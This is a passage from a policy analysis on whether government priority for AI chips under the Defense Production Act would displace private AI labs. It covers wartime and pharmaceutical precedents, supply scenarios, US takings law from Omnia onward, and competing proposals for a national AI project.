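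The shortage ended even though the vaccines kept their priority. On 30 March 2021 Horizon announced that American regulators had let it produce more vials in each manufacturing slot, and it began supplying the drug again in April. Chip companies can sometimes increase supply in a similar way, without a new factory, by getting more working chips from each wafer. But they already have strong reasons to do this and usually don't need a regulator's permission.

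The vaccine makers gained production time when thousands of Americans were dying of Covid-19 every week, so the priority was easy to justify. It isn't clear how many extra doses the cancelled slots produced or how much sooner the vaccines were ready. The harm fell heavily on one small group because Horizon depended on a single plant. Cancelling the same number of slots across a dozen drugs and several plants might have caused only short delays.

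### Huawei and China's largest foundry

The closest parallel to priority for AI chips is in China. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that advanced chips had become so scarce there that officials were intervening in how SMIC, the country's largest foundry, distributed its output. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI accelerators, was getting priority.

Huawei sells chips and cloud services to others, so this differs from priority for a public project. Chinese AI developers may get accelerators sooner if they are willing to use Huawei's. Rival designers that also need SMIC's advanced processes will probably lose out. The case shows that a government will rank a chip foundry's customers in peacetime, but it gives little evidence of how much those rivals lose, because the number of wafers involved and the length of the rivals' wait are not public.

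### Small claims, large claims and AI chips

Priority worked best when few buyers had it and they needed only a small part of the supply. The bomb project could jump General Electric's queue because it used the AAA rating sparingly, and most of the company's other customers probably lost little. The military programmes of 1942 together needed more than the country could make, so ranking them failed and the government had to ration.

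The Tepezza case is an important exception, because a claim that was small for the industry still took everything from one customer at one plant. The order for 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs is also small by any of these standards, at about 1.2% of the market. But a single quarter's delivery of 25,000 could be a smaller cloud company's whole supply, and the rating rules let Nvidia choose which customers wait. The government could reduce this risk by asking Nvidia to spread the loss across customers.

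A project that took a quarter of the supply would be much closer to the situation of 1942, particularly if other programmes also won ratings. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 GPUs and the project has a rating for 25. The armed forces then get ratings for 15, and the labs get ratings for 70 as government contractors. Rated orders now total 110, so the project no longer has a clear claim to its 25. A quota would be safer for the project, but in practice that means an allocation order with fixed amounts for each group of buyers. Officials would then have to decide how many chips OpenAI, Google and the universities should get, which they can avoid with a single rated order.

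Diverting GPUs should be easier than diverting supplies to the bomb project was. The project needed valves and transformers made to its own designs, so factories had to rearrange their work. Nvidia can send standard GPUs to a different buyer without rearranging production.

A state-backed AI project would find it harder to get supplies that others don't need than the American government did in 1942, when it could halt car production and borrow silver from the Treasury. AI buyers already outbid most phone and car makers for advanced chips, and an accelerator can't work without its high-bandwidth memory. The government could also order machinists moved between two plants in Wisconsin, but most of the factories an AI project would depend on are in Taiwan and South Korea.

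A delay also does more harm when equipment ages quickly. An 80-day delay is less than 1% of an airliner's life if the plane is useful for 25 years, but more than 4% of a GPU's life if the chip is useful for five. That time is lost at the start, when the chip is worth most. But AI chip output has been growing so fast that other buyers can make up a one-off loss much sooner than Eastern could replace a missing jet.

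In the wartime cases, people also expected the priority to end. The War Production Board closed in November 1945, within three months of Japan's surrender, and its successor steadily relaxed the controls. The leaders of an AI project would want the next generation of chips as soon as they had the current one, so suppliers and their other customers would have good reason to doubt a promise that the priority was temporary.

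## Whether chip priority would displace private labs

A government could give an AI project priority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for chips without telling any of them to stop work. The project would still displace them if they couldn't get enough chips and it took their place at the frontier. The test for displacement could be whether the labs have fewer chips than before, whether they have fallen behind the project, or whether they can't train frontier models at all.

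### Testing three sizes of project

A small project might take 5% of one year's new chips, roughly the 400,000 Vera Rubin GPUs that five governments could order together, while a large one might take 25% and a dominant one 50%. The table assumes that the project gets first claim on new chips for one year, 2027, when chip companies sell about 80 million H100-equivalents, 2.5 times as many as in 2026. Without the project, the five largest labs would get 44% of these chips and OpenAI alone 13%, the same shares as in 2025. Each range runs from a cut shared proportionally among all buyers to a cut that falls entirely on the labs.

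| | 5% project | 25% project | 50% project |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips the labs lose | 5–11% | 25–57% | 50–100% |
| Labs' new chips in 2027, compared with 2026 | 2.2–2.4 times | 1.1–1.9 times | 0–1.25 times |
| Project's chips at the end of 2027 | 4 million | 20 million | 40 million |
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2027 | 15–16 million | 10–14 million | 6–11 million |

The labs would rarely have fewer chips than before, because they would keep their existing chips and add any new ones they received. Their yearly deliveries would also exceed those of 2026 unless the project took more than 60% of supply, or more than about 26% if the labs bore the whole cut. But a project of any size would leave them with fewer chips than they expected, unless other users bore the whole cut. The comparison with expectations matters more, because labs sign up customers and investors based on chips they haven't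 received yet.

A small project could still badly hurt one company. If the whole 5% came out of OpenAI's deliveries, the company would lose 4 million of about 10 million new chips. A start-up that had booked enough chips for a single training run could lose all of them.

The labs could fall behind the project in chips well before it dominated the market. On these assumptions, the project and OpenAI would end the year with the same number of chips if the project took about 18% of supply. A small project would have about a quarter as many chips as OpenAI, and a large one would have 1.5 to 2 times as many.

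The answer changes if private computing becomes more concentrated. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the largest two or three AI developers would each use 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. A lab with 20% would have about 26 million H100-equivalents without the project, and a little over 20 million after its share of a 25% cut. It would then have about as much compute as the large project.

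Private labs already have trained models, code and experienced staff, so a state-backed project that started from nothing might need a year or more to catch up, even with twice the hardware. But labs use many of their chips to serve customers, while the project could put nearly all of its chips into research. If it also hired an existing lab's researchers, it could pull ahead quickly.

Stopping the labs from training frontier models would take much more. Berg and Ho's estimates imply that the largest training run up to mid-2025 would need only about 36,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. If a dominant project took every new chip the labs were expecting in 2027, OpenAI would still have about 6 million H100-equivalents. It couldn't use them all for one run, because labs also need chips for other work. Dean expected the leading lab to spend 35% of its compute on research experiments and 20% on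 generating training data by the end of 2027. But even a tenth of OpenAI's chips would allow a 100-day run about 16 times as large as the mid-2025 record.

A second year would be much worse for the labs. If the dominant project kept its half of supply through 2028 and the labs still bore the whole cut, the project would have about 140 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI would have 6 million. OpenAI could keep training useful models but would hardly be at the frontier. If all buyers shared the cut in proportion, OpenAI would have about 24 million, a sixth of the project's total, and might stay close if its methods were better.

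### The case that priority is displacement by another name

About three quarters of the chips the five labs were using at the end of 2025 had arrived during that year. A lab's next model therefore depends mostly on hardware it doesn't have yet. It can't replace a lost delivery elsewhere, because other suppliers are sold out too. It can outbid a smaller company for rented machines, but that only shifts the shortage to the smaller company. Better algorithms would help it do more with fewer chips, but the project would probably be improving its algorithms too.

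On this view, a government that decides who gets chips first also decides which labs stay at the frontier, without outlawing private AI development or buying any of the companies. Outsiders might not notice, because a model delayed six months by a lack of chips looks much like one delayed by a bad training run.

The labs might also join the project voluntarily. Suppose three labs each expect 10 million new chips, and the project takes half of each lab's delivery. The project then has 15 million chips and each lab has 5 million. If one lab joins and brings its chips, its researchers can work with 20 million. The second lab must then join as well or compete against a project with four times as many chips as it has. If it joins, the third lab faces a project with five times as many. Each lab therefore has a reason to join once the project exists, even if all three would have preferred that it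 never existed.

A lab that joined the state project might have to give up control of its models, some of its profits and the freedom to publish or sell what it makes. Its chip orders for commercial work would stay in the ordinary queue. Its best researchers would probably move to wherever the chips were, and the commercial side would shrink. The company could survive as a contractor that no longer decides which frontier models to build.

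Early signs suggest that labs and the government could come to such terms, though chip priority is not known to have played a part. In May 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the AI company Reflection had agreed to supply models to the US Department of Energy and use the department's computing power for Genesis Mission research. Reflection remains a separate company, so this is closer to a partnership than to absorption. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that senior officials had discussed acquiring stakes in major AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that OpenAI could voluntarily give the government shares.

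### What the labs would keep

Defenders of priority can reply that the state pays for the chips it takes, but this protects Nvidia, which receives its usual price, much better than it protects the labs. A lab whose chips go to the project keeps its money but, in a shortage, can't use it to buy the same chips elsewhere.

A better answer is that the labs' installed chips let them go on serving customers, earning revenue and training models while they wait. Growth in supply also helps. If a project takes a quarter of one year's output and other buyers share the loss, they fall only about four months behind in new chips. How much growth helps in later years depends on how the government defines its claim. A claim to a fixed 20 million H100-equivalents a year takes 25% of supply in 2027 but only 10% in 2028, if output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. A claim to 25% of output takes 50 million in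 2028, and the labs never catch up while the claim lasts.

The cut might also fall on other users, since the five labs get less than half of new chips. Smaller cloud customers usually have less money and weaker contracts, and the US government could use export licences to shift some of the loss to foreign buyers. But these buyers may be able to absorb less of it than the 2025 figures suggest. Dean expected big companies to crowd out smaller ones even without a public project. In that forecast, smaller American owners' share of compute falls from 18% to 9% by 2027, and the rest of the world's falls from 9% to 5%.

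The government has a reason to keep the labs supplied with chips, because it is one of their customers. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House worried in May 2026 that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government users of its Mythos model. Anthropic denied it. Officials with that worry would be reluctant to cut Anthropic's chip deliveries, unless they expected the project's own models to replace Mythos.

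Much also depends on whether the labs may use the project's machines. If a project takes 25% of supply and all buyers share the cut, the labs lose chips equal to 11% of supply. They could make up the lost computing by using 44% of the project's time. If the labs alone bore the cut, they would need all of the project's time. Either way, a lab that has to apply to the government for time is less independent than one with its own chips, especially if the government decides which research qualifies.

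A project that takes 5% of supply once, spreads the loss across chip buyers and rents spare computing time to the labs wouldn't displace the labs on any of the tests. One that takes half of supply every year, mostly from the labs, and doesn't share the machines would displace them, even if no official intended it. Between those extremes, duration probably matters more than share. The labs could recover from losing 25% for one year, but an open-ended claim would change what their investors were willing to fund.

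### Whether a displaced lab could claim compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If the government took chips that a lab had a signed contract to buy from Nvidia, the main obstacle to the lab recovering its losses would be the US Supreme Court's decision in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923).

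In May 1917 Omnia acquired a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at less than the market price. Omnia's lawyers said that the contract covered 18,000 tons, for delivery in 1918. In October 1917, before any deliveries, the government requisitioned all the plate Allegheny would make in 1918. It told Allegheny not to fulfil Omnia's contract and said it would take over Allegheny's plant if the company tried. Omnia's lawyers put the loss at $990,000.

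The Court accepted that the contract was property and that the government would have to pay for taking it. But it held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, which was "not appropriated but ended". The Court reasoned that if Allegheny had refused to deliver, the government would have enforced the requisition law, not Omnia's contract. If the government hadn't paid, Allegheny could have claimed just compensation, not the price that Omnia had agreed. The government had therefore not taken over Omnia's rights under the contract.

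The justices were also worried about the cost of ruling for Omnia. During the war the government had taken over railways, steel mills, shipyards and the output of many factories. If Omnia was right, the government would owe money to everyone who had a contract with any of them.

A lab waiting for Nvidia GPUs would be in much the same position as Omnia. The government would place its own rated order, Nvidia would fill it first, and the sale would not involve the lab's contract. The lab's claim might be weaker than Omnia's, because a priority rating usually delays a delivery without cancelling it. The Defense Production Act also protects Nvidia from damages for delays that a rated order causes, so the lab might recover nothing from Nvidia or the government.

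The Court soon limited this rule. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corporation v. United States* (1924), a company had agreed to buy a ship for $831,630 and had paid the builder $419,500. The ship was about 19% complete when the government requisitioned it in August 1917. Officials ordered the builder to finish it under the existing contract and paid only the instalments still due. The Court held that this time the government had taken the contract itself, along with the benefit of the buyer's payments, plans and low price.

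The company was entitled to what a willing buyer would have paid to take over its contract. Such ships were then worth $200 a ton, or about $1.7 million for this one, and the company still owed roughly $412,000. It claimed the difference, but the Court wouldn't simply award that amount, because a buyer in 1917 would also have allowed for the wait and for the risk that wartime controls would delay the ship.

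A lab would have a similar claim if it had prepaid for particular racks and the government took those racks on the lab's terms and put the lab's deposit towards the price. Officials could easily avoid this by placing a separate order and leaving Nvidia to return the deposit or deliver the lab's racks later. Prepaying therefore gives a lab some protection against a careless requisition, but probably not against an ordinary rated order.

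Labs that rent would have to rely on other cases. In *Duckett & Co. v. United States* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when the government took over a pier, it also took a company's lease on it and owed that company compensation. A lab that leases a whole data centre could make the same argument if the government took the building. Most cloud contracts are different, because the cloud company keeps the machines and often decides which ones a customer uses. A right to a set number of computing hours looks more like Omnia's right to future steel.

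The U.S. Supreme Court's *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931) would help a lab that owned chips in someone else's data centre. The paper company had a right to draw water from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls, and New York law treated that right as real estate. In the First World War, the government requisitioned all the electricity the canal could produce, and the paper company lost its water for nearly ten months. The Court ruled that the government owed the paper company compensation, even though the power went to private companies doing war work. By the same reasoning, the government couldn't avoid paying for a lab's own GPUs by handing them to a contractor.

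Later courts have continued to follow *Omnia*. In *NL Industries v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit agreed that losing a customer because of government action was not a taking. NL Industries was also one step further removed from the government's action, which was against another company, Allied-General. A lab that expected to rent GPUs from Amazon would have the same problem if the rated order went to Nvidia.

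The closest case to a public project taking over the labs' work is that of Huntleigh, an airport security company that screened passengers and baggage under contracts with airlines. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* explains that Congress gave that job to the federal government after the attacks of September 2001. Huntleigh lost its market, but the Federal Circuit held that Congress had only frustrated its expectations, according to LexPlug's *Huntleigh USA Corporation v. United States*. If a government can replace an industry's services without owing its companies anything, it can probably also outcompete the labs with chips it bought first without owing them anything.

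A lab could still try to stop an unlawful order, since *Omnia* concerns losses from lawful action. The lab could also argue that the Court's later decisions on regulations that go too far should apply to contracts, but judges would have to depart from a century of precedent to agree.

The rule makes priority look cheaper than it is, because the government pays the same for an order of 100,000 GPUs whether the delay costs other buyers almost nothing or several billion dollars. Officials so have little financial reason to care who waits. Congress could change this by paying displaced customers a fixed amount for each month of delay, which would encourage the agency to take chips from the customers who need them least.

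### One project or several

Proposals for a national AI project differ in how far they would go beyond priority access to chips. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario of rapid AI progress in which the White House fears losing its lead over China. It draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from trailing American companies and give them to the leading one, a fictional lab called OpenBrain. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The other American companies' combined share would fall from 50% to 20%, since American companies hold 70% in total.

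This is much harsher than priority for new chips, because the trailing labs would lose machines they were already using. The Act doesn't clearly allow it, since the power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a legal and political "nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resist, but suggest the government might win them over by bringing them into the project. They present the scenario as a forecast and say they hope it doesn't happen.

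*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) favours a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy, in which officials supervise security and control while private labs do the technical work. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run a state-backed AI project well from day to day.

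Money is one reason for that design. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget, and their spending has more than doubled since. Harris and Harris would therefore let private investors pay for much of the project and earn a return from any models it could safely sell. They want to concentrate those investments in a single project and mention a possible merger of labs, with revenue divided according to each company's market value. Investors would do much better than Omnia did, but the labs would stop competing with one another.

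Their security plans would also increase demand for new chips. They want data centres built from scratch at remote sites, because they think existing ones are too easy to attack. After touring one with former special forces operators, they estimated that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site for more than six months. If a project can't safely use the labs' current buildings, it will need a large share of the next chip deliveries, even if the labs have joined it.

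Critics object that a single project could slow progress. In *AI 2027*, the president's advisers warn that nationalising the leading lab would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought accepts that pooling chips would speed up development, but says that more bureaucracy and less innovation could cancel the gain. It leans against a single project, mainly because that would concentrate so much power.

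The value of competition is easy to underestimate. If each of four independent labs has a 30% chance of finding an important new method this year, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A merged project with all their chips would need a 76% chance to do as well. The advantage of having four labs is smaller in practice, because they hire from one another and try many of the same ideas. A lab may also keep its discovery secret, so that the others don't benefit. But several labs give a country several chances at good management, and bad management is harder to detect in a single project because there are no rivals to compare it with.

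Supporters can answer that some work needs more chips in one place than any lab can get, and that Berg and Ho expected pooling alone to save a year. Slower progress might even be welcome if it made AI safer. Harris and Harris want a long lead over China partly because it would give researchers more time to learn how to control very capable systems. This argument works only if the project uses its lead for that research, because cutting the labs' chips while the project races ahead would mainly change who takes the risk.

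Favouritism is a more immediate concern, because the government would have to choose which labs to hire and which to leave waiting for chips. In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and set a deadline of 5:01 on a Friday afternoon for the company to give in, Platformer reported. An official who could delay a lab's chips could apply the same pressure less publicly. A lab might change its safety policies, or stop criticising the administration, to keep its deliveries on time.

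The present queue isn't neutral either, because Nvidia decides who gets its chips first and owns part of some of the labs. A public rule that set the project's share, spread the loss among customers and expired on a fixed date could be fairer than private bargaining. But unlike Nvidia, the government can prosecute a customer, refuse it an export licence or cancel its defence contracts, so the government's preferences need stricter limits. It would help to publish which customers' deliveries were rescheduled and to have an independent body award time on the project's machines.

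Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, would avoid much of this conflict by giving the project a different purpose. Chessen is a fellow at the research institute RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They prefer an open, civilian programme like Apollo to a secret military one, which they argue would make the public distrust AI, concentrate power and encourage a dangerous race with China. They also doubt that AGI will be a single decisive weapon, and expect the country that uses AI most widely to gain the most from it.

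Their programme would pay for education, energy, shared data, safety research and practical uses of AI in fields such as health care. It would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect because they have invested heavily in generative AI. Much of that work doesn't require a huge training run, and the labs could take part without merging.

Chessen and Martell put the annual cost of a programme on Apollo's scale at about $100 billion. If 80% of that went on hardware, it would equal about 9% of expected AI server sales in 2027, but the other spending they list would probably leave much less than 80% for hardware. Private labs would lose few chips, and some would gain customers. The programme's civilian aims would make a priority rating harder to justify, so it might have to wait behind the labs for chips.
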